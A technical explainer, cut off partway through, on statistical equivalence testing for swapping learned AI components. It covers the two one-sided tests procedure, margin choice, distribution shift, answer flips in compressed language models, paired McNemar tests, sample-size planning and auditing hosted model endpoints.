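# Testing Whether One AI Component Can Safely Replace Another When Inputs Shift

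## What it means for one component to replace another

Much software now contains learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Operators often replace these models, whether by compressing a language model to run on cheaper hardware, retraining a classifier on newer records, or moving to a successor because a provider has retired the old version. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the new version can do the old one's job. With conventional code, an engineer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. That check doesn't work for a learned model, so the decision rests on statistics instead. The old version may not even reproduce its own outputs, and two versions that differ on many individual items can still do equally well overall.

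A *component*, the unit being replaced, is a learned model together with the software, prompt and hardware used to run it. The definition includes all of these because changing any of them can change the outputs.

Even a replacement that the provider recommends may behave quite differently from the original. Groq, a company that hosts language models, named GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compared the two models as judges that either approve or decline. Of 50 decisions, 19 reversed, and the approval rate fell from 46% to 12%. The comparison was not part of the original plan and called the two models in slightly different ways, which may explain some of the gap, but the results still give no basis for assuming that the models are interchangeable.

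### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

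Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from sampling different answers to a fixed question (prediction noise) from the variation that comes from having picked these test questions and not others (data noise). If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ with random draw $\epsilon$, the two add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon A] + \operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon A].$$

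The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise. Wang illustrates data noise with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B 52. Even if both models are deterministic, a different draw of 100 questions would move either score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is little evidence that B is better.

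Greedy decoding does not remove all the randomness either. Computers round numbers, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how the software groups requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and everything after that point may change. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups that differed in the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the batch size. For one reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9 percentage points on a small set of contest mathematics problems and about 1 point on a larger mathematics test. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation on the small set was zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that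 a hosted model's answer to one request can therefore depend on which other requests share its batch.

Changing the training seed also produces a different model, because this number fixes the random values training starts from and the random order in which it takes the data. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed in their pretraining seed. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 points on another.

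Whether the seed matters depends on what the operator intends to swap. An operator who installs one particular trained file can treat it as fixed. A firm that retrains every month and wants to claim that its procedure yields good replacements must account for the variation between training runs, which more test items will not reduce. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, 95% intervals that ignored the seeds contained the true difference between two training methods only about 53% of the time when seeds varied most. Adding runs did not help, because the calculation still left the seeds out.

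### Four things "equivalent" can mean

The strongest claim is that both components have *the same output distribution*, meaning that for every input, they produce each possible output with the same probability. If so, any measure of harm computed from the input and output also has the same distribution for both. This claim is rarely true of two different models, and it is often unnecessary.

Most published comparisons test the claim that the two components have *the same average loss within a margin*. Loss is any number that scores how bad an outcome is, and the margin is the largest difference the evaluators declared acceptable before they saw the data. A third claim is that the new component is *no worse in any group* of users or inputs. A fourth is that it is *no worse in the tail*, meaning that its worst outcomes are neither more frequent nor more severe.

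A new component can match the old one's average accuracy and still do much worse for one group. Suppose a public office uses a component to sort letters, nine in ten of them in English and the rest in Welsh. The old version sorts 90% correctly in each language. The new one sorts 91% of the English letters correctly and 81% of the Welsh ones. Its average is still 0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 81 = 90%, but the error rate for Welsh letters nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. Knopov and Shvai give a real example, in which they compared two ways to train an image model by how well the models recognised images from outside the training data. Averaged over five sets of such images, the scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. On individual sets, the difference reached +0.028 and −0.012, both beyond the margin of 0.01.

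Two components can also have equal average delays but differ in their worst cases. Suppose the old component delays each of 1,000 deliveries by one minute, and the new one makes 999 on time and the last 1,000 minutes late. Both average one minute of delay. A test on 200 deliveries would miss a one-in-a-thousand failure with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, and the new component would then look better than the old. Similarly, Knopov and Shvai warn that if a small fraction of training runs fails outright, five runs will often contain no failure, and a test of the mean will find equivalence far too often.

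Drug regulators faced a similar ambiguity decades ago. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) distinguishes average, population and individual bioequivalence. Individual bioequivalence concerns the difference between two formulations within the same patient, rather than the difference between two averages.

### Why a missing difference proves nothing

An ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that two averages are equal and rejects it when the data would be unlikely if that were true. If the test does not reject the hypothesis, the averages may be equal, or there may be too little data to detect a difference. If failing to reject counted as showing equivalence, a careless experiment would be the easiest way to show it.

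Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), addressed this problem for generic drugs in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). He criticised the standard practice of the time, which was to accept two formulations as equivalent if a test found no difference and had an estimated 80% chance of finding one that mattered. In his example of a small study with equivalence limits of ±20 units, an observed difference of 10 counted as equivalent when the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) was 6. The same difference did not count as equivalent when the standard error was 2, even though that measurement is more precise. The practice also accepted too many formulations that were not equivalent. In larger studies, the chance of accepting two that truly differed by the limit could reach 12%.

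His alternative, the *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST), turns the burden of proof around. Let $\Delta$ be the true average score of the new component minus that of the old, and $\delta$ the margin. There are two null hypotheses, and each states that the components differ too much:

$$H_{01}: \Delta \le -\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{02}: \Delta \ge \delta.$$

The analyst declares equivalence only after rejecting both, each at the 5% level. With an estimate $\hat\Delta$, a standard error SE and a reasonably large sample, that requires

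$$\frac{\hat\Delta+\delta}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat\Delta-\delta}{\text{SE}} < -1.645.$$

Running two tests does not double the risk of falsely claiming equivalence. A component cannot be both too bad and too good, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and a false claim requires rejecting the true one.

Rearranging the two inequalities gives $\hat\Delta - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -\delta$ and $\hat\Delta + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta$. The left-hand sides are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, so TOST at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that this interval lies wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

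Suppose a new component scores 0.5 points lower than the old one, with a standard error of 1.0 and a margin of 2 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to +1.1. It contains zero, so the data do not show a difference, but it also extends past −2, so they do not show equivalence. With four times as many items and the same observed drop, the standard error halves, the interval becomes −1.3 to +0.3, and the data show equivalence. With twenty-five times as many items and the same observed drop, the data would show that the new component scores lower but that the drop is within the margin.

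| Test items | Standard error | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1.0 | −2.1 to +1.1 | no | no |
| 4n | 0.5 | −1.3 to +0.3 | no | yes |
| 25n | 0.2 | −0.8 to −0.2 | yes | yes |

(The standard error falls this way only if it comes from the items. If it comes from training seeds, the operator needs more runs.)

The case in the last row occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models do equally well in both languages, to within a margin of 10 points. All twelve models that scored above the floor passed, though four of them had a detectable difference of at most 4.8 points.

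*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng et al., 2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and applied an equivalence test (TOST) to the agreement within the group. The test supported equivalence on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on judgments of political statements (p = 0.155). The second result is inconclusive and does not show that the model stood out from the humans. Agreement within a group can also stay the same while individual labels change.

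TOST rarely establishes equivalence when there is little data. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a test that declares equivalence more readily. Its p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values, so one-sided values of 0.44 and 0.40 give 0.04. Schuirmann objected that a study with such values is inadequate on both sides and should have no chance of success, and he was surely right. Knopov and Shvai's comparison of training methods had only two runs per method. Its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043 against a margin of 0.01, and they estimated that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence, even before it began. Researchers can use sample-size formulas to detect this problem in advance.

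Many replacements need only half of the procedure. If nobody minds an improvement, the analyst can test $H_{01}$ alone. Rejecting it supports a claim of *non-inferiority*, which means the new component is not worse by the margin or more. In the example, the interval starting at −2.1 fails this test too, and the one starting at −1.3 passes. The European Medicines Agency sets a stricter level for drug trials, requiring the whole two-sided 95% interval to lie on the right side of the margin. The full procedure is still better when a change in either direction causes trouble, for instance when people downstream have tuned a threshold to the old scores.

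All these calculations depend on an accurate standard error. If it is too small, the interval is too narrow and it becomes too easy to conclude that the components are equivalent. *M-GATE* (2026), which used TOST to compare language models at temperature 0 and at their default temperature, acknowledges a simplification that can cause this problem. Its pooled translation results treat items as independent, although the same English sentence recurs across languages.

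### Choosing the margin

Any two components count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough, so a claim of equivalence is only as good as the reason for choosing its margin. Schuirmann wrote that the limits should be set by experts in medicine and pharmacy, "not by the statistician!" The usual criterion in his field was ±20%. According to the FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, the agency recommended TOST in 1992, with a 90% interval for the ratio of the two averages that should usually fall between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric for ratios because 1/0.8 = 1.25. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) is the current guidance.

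Machine learning has no such convention, and one borrowed from another field would mean little. Knopov and Shvai propose using the smallest difference that would change the practical decision. In their case, one training method was more complicated to implement, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 would not justify the extra work. An outsider can dispute that judgment because it weighs effort against benefit. The European Medicines Agency likewise requires both clinical and statistical grounds for the choice and offers no rule that covers every situation. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), intended to replace its older guideline on margins, was open for comment until 31 May 2026.

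The choice of margin can determine whether two components count as equivalent. When Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates (the size of the steps in training) on a sentiment task, the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.0067 to 0.0101. The two settings are equivalent at a margin of 0.02 but not at 0.01, which the interval exceeds by 0.0001. Anyone who picks the margin after seeing such an interval can therefore choose the result. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions inside language models that call software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of ±7 points after the main outcomes had been inspected. All five comparisons passed, and *PRISM* properly labels the result exploratory. Equivalence claims often have no margin at all. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 such claims and found that none declared a numerical tolerance in advance.

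In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) propose dropping the fixed margin. They argue that people can rarely justify one, so analysts should instead report the smallest bound that the data support at a stated confidence. In the example above, that bound would be 2.1 points, or 1.3 with four times the items. Decision-makers can then compare it with the difference they can tolerate. Critics reply that this method will always find the difference to be below the bound, so the finding confirms nothing. Koobs and Koning answer that the bound still covers the true difference with the stated probability, which is what a decision-maker needs. Their case is good when many users with different tolerances rely on one evaluation. When a contract or regulator requires a yes-or-no answer, someone must still set a margin, preferably before the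 test. Reporting the interval next to the margin serves both situations.

The guarantee in their proposal holds only for a confidence level chosen in advance. It fails if an analyst tries several levels and keeps the most favorable bound. Koobs and Koning solve this problem with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

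### When use differs from the test

Everything so far concerns the population the test items came from. A change in that population between testing and use is a *distribution shift*, and its two forms require different evidence.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct outcomes stays the same. In the sorting office, suppose Welsh letters rise from a tenth of the post to half. The old component still gets 90% right, but the new one now gets 0.5 × 91 + 0.5 × 81 = 86%. The two are no longer equivalent, even though neither has changed. In general, if $d(x)$ is the expected difference between the components on input $x$, the test estimates the average of $d(x)$ over test inputs, while users experience its average over the inputs they send. An analyst who knows the new mix can reweight the old results if the test contained enough letters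 of each kind. The discussion of image classifiers covers bounds for cases where the mix is uncertain.

Under *outcome shift*, the correct outcome for the same input changes. For example, the office reorganises, and complaints about bills now belong to another department. The labels on the old test letters are then out of date, and $d(x)$ itself has changed. Reweighting the old letters cannot recover the new $d(x)$, which can only be estimated from newly labelled letters.

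Two components with the same output distribution for every input would stay equivalent under either kind of shift, which makes this very demanding claim useful in practice. Even a flawless test showing that two components have the same average performance on one benchmark does not establish that their averages would match elsewhere. Knopov and Shvai point out that resampling a benchmark's items shows how much the result depends on which items were included, but not whether the benchmark resembles the intended use.

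### When results steer the evaluation

The 5% error rate of TOST assumes a plan that the results do not influence. Evaluators break that assumption in two ways.

They may choose *when to stop*. If a team runs TOST every morning on the data so far and stops on the first day the test passes, each run is another chance to pass by luck, so the risk of a false claim exceeds 5%. This is called peeking, and it may not look like cheating. Knopov and Shvai recommend a small pilot to estimate the variance before the main experiment. They exclude the pilot runs from the final test because otherwise the sample size would depend on some of the data being tested. For live monitoring, confidence sequences solve the problem because they stay valid however often the team checks the results.

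Developers may also choose which candidate to test next based on earlier scores. Suppose a team tests twenty new components, each on fresh data, and each is truly worse than the old one by exactly the margin. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team reuses a single test set, it also tends to keep changes that happen to suit those items, so the test set gradually becomes training data. A confidence sequence for one candidate does not correct for how that candidate was selected. Testing the finalist on fresh items does, as long as the team does not go back and try again.

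## Compressed language models compared on a benchmark

A language model contains billions of numbers called weights, which are learned in training and usually stored at 16 bits each. Quantization, the most common way to compress a model, rounds them to 8 or 4 bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Developers then offer the compressed model as a replacement for the original, usually on the evidence that its benchmark score has hardly changed.

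Replacing one model with another can change many answers while barely changing the overall score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. One version was compressed with a method called GPTQ and the other with AWQ. Both methods run a small calibration sample of text through the model to decide how to round its weights. Singh ran the comparison with five samples, giving both methods the same text each time. On average, GPTQ solved 74.28% of the problems and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. The table sorts the problems by which version solved them.

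| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ right | 65.16% | 9.12% | 74.28% |
| GPTQ wrong | 8.54% | 17.18% | 25.72% |
| Total | 73.70% | 26.30% | 100% |

The versions have a *disagreement rate* of 9.12 + 8.54 = 17.66%, which is the share of problems that exactly one of two components gets right. Papers also call this rate churn, and each such problem a flip. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so the scores differ by 9.12 − 8.54 = 0.58 percentage points. The rate excludes problems on which both versions give different wrong answers. If those are included, 28.7% of the answers differ.

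Singh picked this example because it is easy to read, but it is the most extreme of eight. To see what is typical, Singh collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, most of them between a compressed model and its original on a single task. The models had from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median disagreement rate was 12%, about five times the median accuracy change of 2.2 points. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracies, the two models got different questions right. On one 198-question geography test, for example, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

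The factor of five depends on the length of the test, so it is weaker evidence about compression than it seems. Most of the comparisons cover a single subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and many are short. If compression flips 12% of the answers on a 110-question test with no true gain or loss, chance alone typically moves the score by 2.2 points. On a longer test, the score would move less, but the disagreement rate would stay the same. The collection is also not a fair sample of compressed models. It combines volunteers' versions of models from 2023 with one vendor's tests of its own, newer releases, which had a median disagreement rate of only 4.8%. The collection does establish that models with equal scores often give different answers.

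Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had drawn attention to these flips and explained why they nearly cancel. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so the small rounding errors from compression overturn those answers more easily. When Llama2-70B answered MMLU questions correctly, its chosen option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average, against 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of this model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. Each question has four options, so a changed wrong answer can move to any of three others, only one of them correct. A third or more of these changes can be expected to land on the correct option, which is enough to make gains and losses roughly equal.

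Readers of a typical announcement cannot work out the disagreement rate. Singh's audit covered 16 equivalence claims from method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, none of which declared a margin. Ten relied on words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a measured result. None of the sources released the item-by-item answers needed to calculate the disagreement rate on the tasks in question.

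### What pairing does to the variance

The two-by-two table also gives the right standard error. For each question, let $D$ be 1 if only the old component is right, −1 if only the new one is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. Write $P_b$ for the probability that $D=1$ and $P_c$ for the probability that $D=-1$. The average of $D$ is the loss in accuracy, $P_b-P_c$. Its square, $D^2$, is 1 whenever the components disagree and 0 otherwise, so the average of $D^2$ is the disagreement rate, $p_d = P_b+P_c$. Subtracting the squared mean gives

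$$\operatorname{Var}[D] = p_d - (P_b-P_c)^2.$$

When the loss is small, its square is negligible, so the standard error of the measured loss on $n$ questions is close to $\sqrt{p_d/n}$. For a single pair of files with the rates in the table, this gives $\sqrt{0.1766/1000}$, or 1.33 percentage points.

Ignoring the pairing would mean treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions and adding their variances, which gives a standard error of 1.96 points. This is too large because both versions answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so most of the effect cancels out in the difference. Pairing reduces the standard error most for closely related models. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures of 50% accuracy and 10% disagreement, for which the unpaired calculation overstates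 the standard error by a factor of 2.2.

Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, affect the variance only by adding to the total number of questions. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a comparison needs. In Singh's collection, GPQA, a test of hard science questions, had a median disagreement rate of 4.8%, against 14.0% for the easier MMLU, so the harder benchmark needs only about a third as many questions.

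### Testing for a loss

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar showed how to compare two proportions measured on the same people, using only the people whose two results differ. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon turned this idea into a test for whether a language model has been damaged.

The analyst counts $b$, the questions that only the original got right, and $c$, those that only the new version got right, and sets all other questions aside. If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses:

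$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

If eight of ten flips are harmful, this probability is 56/1024, or 5.5%. If nine are harmful, it is 1.1%. The test is one-sided because it tests only for losses, and exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, whereas McNemar used an approximation.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. The table shows the flips they counted for five changes to the model or its hardware. A negative loss is a gain. The intervals in the last column are calculated from those counts using the variance formula above.

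| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Disagreement rate | Loss (points) | 90% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.10 |
| Older graphics chip | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | −0.31 to 0.03 |
| 8-bit floating-point model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.26 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.10 |
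| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | 1.37 to 2.10 |

The fourth row shows how pairing helps detect a small loss. This version kept the original weights but used 8-bit numbers in the attention step, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, and in the cache of results for those earlier tokens. It lost 0.79 points, which would count as negligible in many announcements. But if harmful and helpful flips were equally likely, a split as uneven as 1,241 harmful to 1,042 helpful would be very unlikely (p = 0.00002). The loss is 4.2 standard errors with pairing but only 1.8 without it.

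They report that the method can detect losses as small as 0.3 points, but the evidence for that figure is weaker. It comes from the same change to a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, which had 453 harmful flips and 395 helpful ones on 20,282 questions. They ran three tests on these results. The first pools all the questions (p = 0.025), the second uses the largest standardised drop on any single benchmark (p = 0.046), and the third combines the p-values from each benchmark using Fisher's method (p = 0.076). They count a loss as detected if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 15%. Guaranteeing 5% would require a threshold of 0.017, and none of the p-values is below that.

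Using several tests can catch damage confined to one benchmark. An 8-bit version of the smaller model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test did not detect a drop (p = 0.21). On GPQA, however, the 8-bit version had 17 harmful flips and 4 helpful ones, and the test for a drop on a single benchmark gave p = 0.014.

The researchers also found a fault that had little to do with rounding. A 4-bit version of the 70B model fell from 57% to 18% accuracy. The drop was much smaller when they ran the same file in different serving software, which points to a bug in the first program. Anyone who considered only the compressed file would have blamed the wrong part of the component.

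### Flips, losses or margins

Dutta and colleagues want developers to report flips alongside accuracy. They argue that a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, so it should be judged by how closely it imitates the original. In their experiments, most compression methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4, models with many flips wrote noticeably worse replies. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the intended use closely resembles the benchmark.

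Kübler and colleagues object that answers flip even without compression. When they reran the same model with the same command, 1.3% of the answers flipped, and changes of hardware or serving software that should have made no difference raised this to as much as 2.8%. The rounding described earlier causes these flips. They also note that a 5% limit on flips would reject the 8-bit floating-point model in the table, which shows no loss. Its disagreement rate is 8.7%, almost the same as the 9.0% of the version with the 8-bit cache, which does show a loss. They add that Dutta and colleagues called differences of up to 2 points negligible without calculating their uncertainty. Many such differences are real losses that a paired test would detect.

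That last point weakens the evidence from MT-Bench. Heavier compression produces both more flips and worse writing, so the two will be correlated even if flips themselves do no harm. To show that flips matter when accuracy is intact, researchers would have to compare models that have equal, precisely measured accuracy but different disagreement rates.

The objection that flips have no natural zero is easier to answer. An evaluator can measure how many flips ordinary reruns produce and report only the excess. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that make decisions in a single pass, Blagojevich and Sunderland subtract the flips caused by restarts, changes of serving software and changes of batch. By that standard, the 8-bit floating-point model in the table did change, although its accuracy stayed about the same. Its flip rate of 8.7% is about three times the highest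 rate among the supposedly harmless changes.

Flips that cancel don't affect a claim of equal average accuracy, but some uses require more than equal accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed versions of language models, gives as examples stored outputs that must still match and regression tests, which check that a new version reproduces the old one's results. In such cases even a change from one wrong answer to another can cause trouble, and the usual disagreement rate leaves those changes out. Including them raised Dutta and colleagues' counts by 20 to 40%.

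Two scores are comparable only if the same scoring rule produced both, because changing the rule can affect a score as much as changing the model. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the same outputs of one uncompressed model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Singh proposes declaring a margin and testing for equivalence within it. McNemar's test can detect a loss but cannot rule one out, and a disagreement rate alone does not show whether the average rose or fell. The intervals in the table show that the 8-bit floating-point model is equivalent to the original even within half a point. The version with the 8-bit cache is measurably worse, but it passes at a margin of 2 points and fails at 1. The version with 4-bit weights narrowly fails at 2 points. A developer who needs to save memory might reasonably accept the 8-bit cache and reject the 4-bit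 weights. P-values alone would not support that choice, since both versions show a clear loss.

The three proposals are less opposed than they sound. An evaluator who has kept the individual answers can report the disagreement rate, McNemar's p-value and the interval without collecting more data, because all three can be calculated from the same table of paired answers.

### How many questions are enough

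Many published comparisons are too small to settle the matter either way. In Singh's collection, 1,207 of the 1,707 showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Planning can prevent this. Singh gives the number of questions needed as

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the margin, $z_{0.95}=1.6449$ reflects the 5% error level, and $z_{0.80}=0.8416$ is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. For the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with $p_d=0.1766$ and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,730.

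With the test's 1,000 questions, the 90% interval for a single pair of files would extend 1.645 × 1.33 = 2.19 points on either side of the estimate, so two versions with equal scores would still have failed a test with a 2-point margin.

But 2,730 questions are also too few to give the stated 80% chance of passing. The equivalence test passes only if the measured difference is within $m - 1.645\,\text{SE}$ of zero. With 2,730 questions, the standard error is 0.804 points, so the measured difference must be within 2 − 1.323 = 0.677 points of zero, or 0.842 standard errors. If the true difference is zero, the estimate falls above this range 20% of the time and below it another 20%, so the chance of passing is 60%.

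For an 80% chance, each side can have only 10%, which requires a z-value of 1.2816:

$$n = \frac{(1.6449+1.2816)^2 \times 0.1766}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}780.$$

Singh explains in an appendix why 1.6449 is the right value for the error level, but keeps 0.8416 for the power without discussing that both one-sided tests have to reject. Knopov and Shvai, who derived a formula for the same kind of test applied to training runs, use 1.2816. Singh's 0.8416 is correct for a non-inferiority test, where the estimate can miss on only one side. For a two-sided claim, the required counts in Singh's tables should rise by about 39%. A typical compressed model on MMLU would then need about 3,000 questions at a 2-point margin, up from 2,164.

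The corrected figure of 3,780 questions is still a minimum, because it assumes no true difference. If AWQ is 0.58 points worse, 3,780 questions give a 65% chance of passing, and an 80% chance requires about 5,450. The standard GSM8K test set contains only 1,319 problems. At this disagreement rate, that is enough to support a claim of equivalence within about 3.4 points, but a 2-point margin would require additional problems from elsewhere.

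Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping the questions that never flip. They added some randomness and ran the original Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The result was the same every time on 5,604 of them. Without those questions, the comparison with the 8-bit cache version still contained 1,662 of its 1,864 flips. This works well for detecting a loss. An equivalence test needs more care, because the same net number of lost answers is a larger share of a shorter test. If the evaluator halves the test, a margin of 1 point on the full benchmark corresponds to 2 points on the remaining questions.

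The correction to the formula hardly affects the audit. Only 11 of the 16 claims came with enough detail to assess, and since none reported a disagreement rate, Singh estimated one from similar comparisons in the collection. Ten of the 11 tests were large enough to detect differences of a point or less, so they are still large enough for a 2-point margin under the corrected formula. The exception is the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010, or about 2,780 after the correction. Most of these developers could have supported a definite claim if they had declared a margin and kept the answers.

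### One file or a way of making files

So far the comparison has been between two particular files, but the results can change when someone makes the files again. Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and AWQ using five calibration samples each, all drawn from the same collection of web text, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing only the calibration sample reversed which method scored higher. For Llama-3.1-8B on all 14,042 MMLU questions, GPTQ scored 4.7 points below AWQ with one sample and 1.8 points above it with another.

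The evidence is firmer on MMLU than on GSM8K. On MMLU, a single method's scores varied across the calibration samples by 5.5 to 17.5 paired standard errors, far more than the limited number of questions could explain. On GSM8K, they varied by only about 2 to 3.5 paired standard errors. Averaging over the five samples made the ranking steadier. When Singh resampled the data, the order of the averages reversed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight combinations. Five samples are too few to show how many samples would be enough in general.

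An operator who installs one downloaded file needs only the formulas above, because the questions are the only source of uncertainty. A claim that AWQ is as good as GPTQ also covers files that nobody has made yet, so the evidence has to come from repeated runs that redo every random step the user will redo. In the 25 copies of BERT that Knopov and Shvai analysed, the seed for the final, task-specific training contributed more variance than the pretraining seed, so a comparison that reused one pretrained model would measure different sources of variance from one that did not.

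Knopov and Shvai write the score of one run as $\mu + a + e$. Here $\mu$ is the method's long-run average, $a$ is the effect of the seed, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $e$ is the noise from the choice of test items, with variance $v$. If each of two methods has $r$ runs, every run has its own test items and the variances are equal, the measured difference has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat\Delta] = \frac{2(\sigma^2+v)}{r}.$$

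More test items reduce only $v$, so however long the test, the variance cannot fall below $2\sigma^2/r$.

Their comparison of two ways to train an image model shows how much this can matter. The standard method scored 0.700 and 0.705 in its two runs, and the alternative scored 0.700 and 0.716. The equivalence test at a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. They estimated that item noise made up only about 14% of the variance between runs. Even with unlimited test images, the standard error of the difference would have fallen only from 0.0080 to about 0.0074, which is still far too large for that margin.

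For an 80% chance of certifying equivalence, each method would have needed about twelve runs if the methods are exactly equal, or about 42 if the true difference is the observed 0.0056. Both figures are rough because the variance was estimated from four runs, and the data are compatible with a requirement anywhere from four runs to several thousand. A pilot experiment narrows this range, but plans based on one tend to overestimate the chance of success. On a collection of 1,000 small image networks, Knopov and Shvai used pilots of five runs per method to plan for an 80% chance of success and got 60 to 66%. Planning with a deliberately high estimate of the variance raised this to between 78 and 80% but required about 50% more runs.

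Some tasks require too many runs for the comparison to be practical. On a small language task where the 25 copies of BERT varied by 6.1 points, certifying two methods to within 1 point would take 636 runs of each. Planners can also overestimate how many runs they need. When all runs use the same test, the spread between their scores already includes any item noise that affects the comparison, so adding $v$ counts that noise twice. For a sentiment task, this would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. However, conclusions from one shared test apply only to that test's items.

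The same approach works on Singh's data if each calibration sample counts as a run. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, GPTQ's lead over AWQ with the five samples was +2.2, +1.6, −2.3, +0.2 and +1.2 points. The 90% interval for the average lead is −1.1 to +2.3, so the two methods are not shown to be equivalent within 2 points on these problems. On MMLU, GPTQ led with every sample, but the interval is 0.2 to 1.1, so the methods are equivalent within 2 points by this test. With only five values, both intervals depend on the assumption that the differences are roughly normal. Both results also describe averages across samples, and a single compressed file can differ from the average. GPTQ was 2.3 points behind with one GSM8K sample despite its small average lead, so anyone installing that file would have to test it separately.

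## A model served through an outside provider

Many companies run published language models, such as Meta's Llama series, and sell access through an *endpoint*, an internet address that accepts a prompt and returns text. To cut costs, a provider may compress the model without telling anyone. It may also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-made, or get a setting wrong. The customer cannot inspect the model's file and has to judge from the returned text alone whether the endpoint runs the published model.

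Accuracy tests like those for compressed models help when the questions have known answers. But many customers want summaries, conversation or code, which are hard to score automatically. Auditors who use benchmarks also tend to choose greedy decoding, which reveals only the most probable token at each step. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore tested the strongest claim of equivalence, that both components have the same output distribution. The auditor chooses some prompts, sends each one to the endpoint several times, and runs the published weights on another computer with the same settings. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the published model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the endpoint, the null hypothesis is

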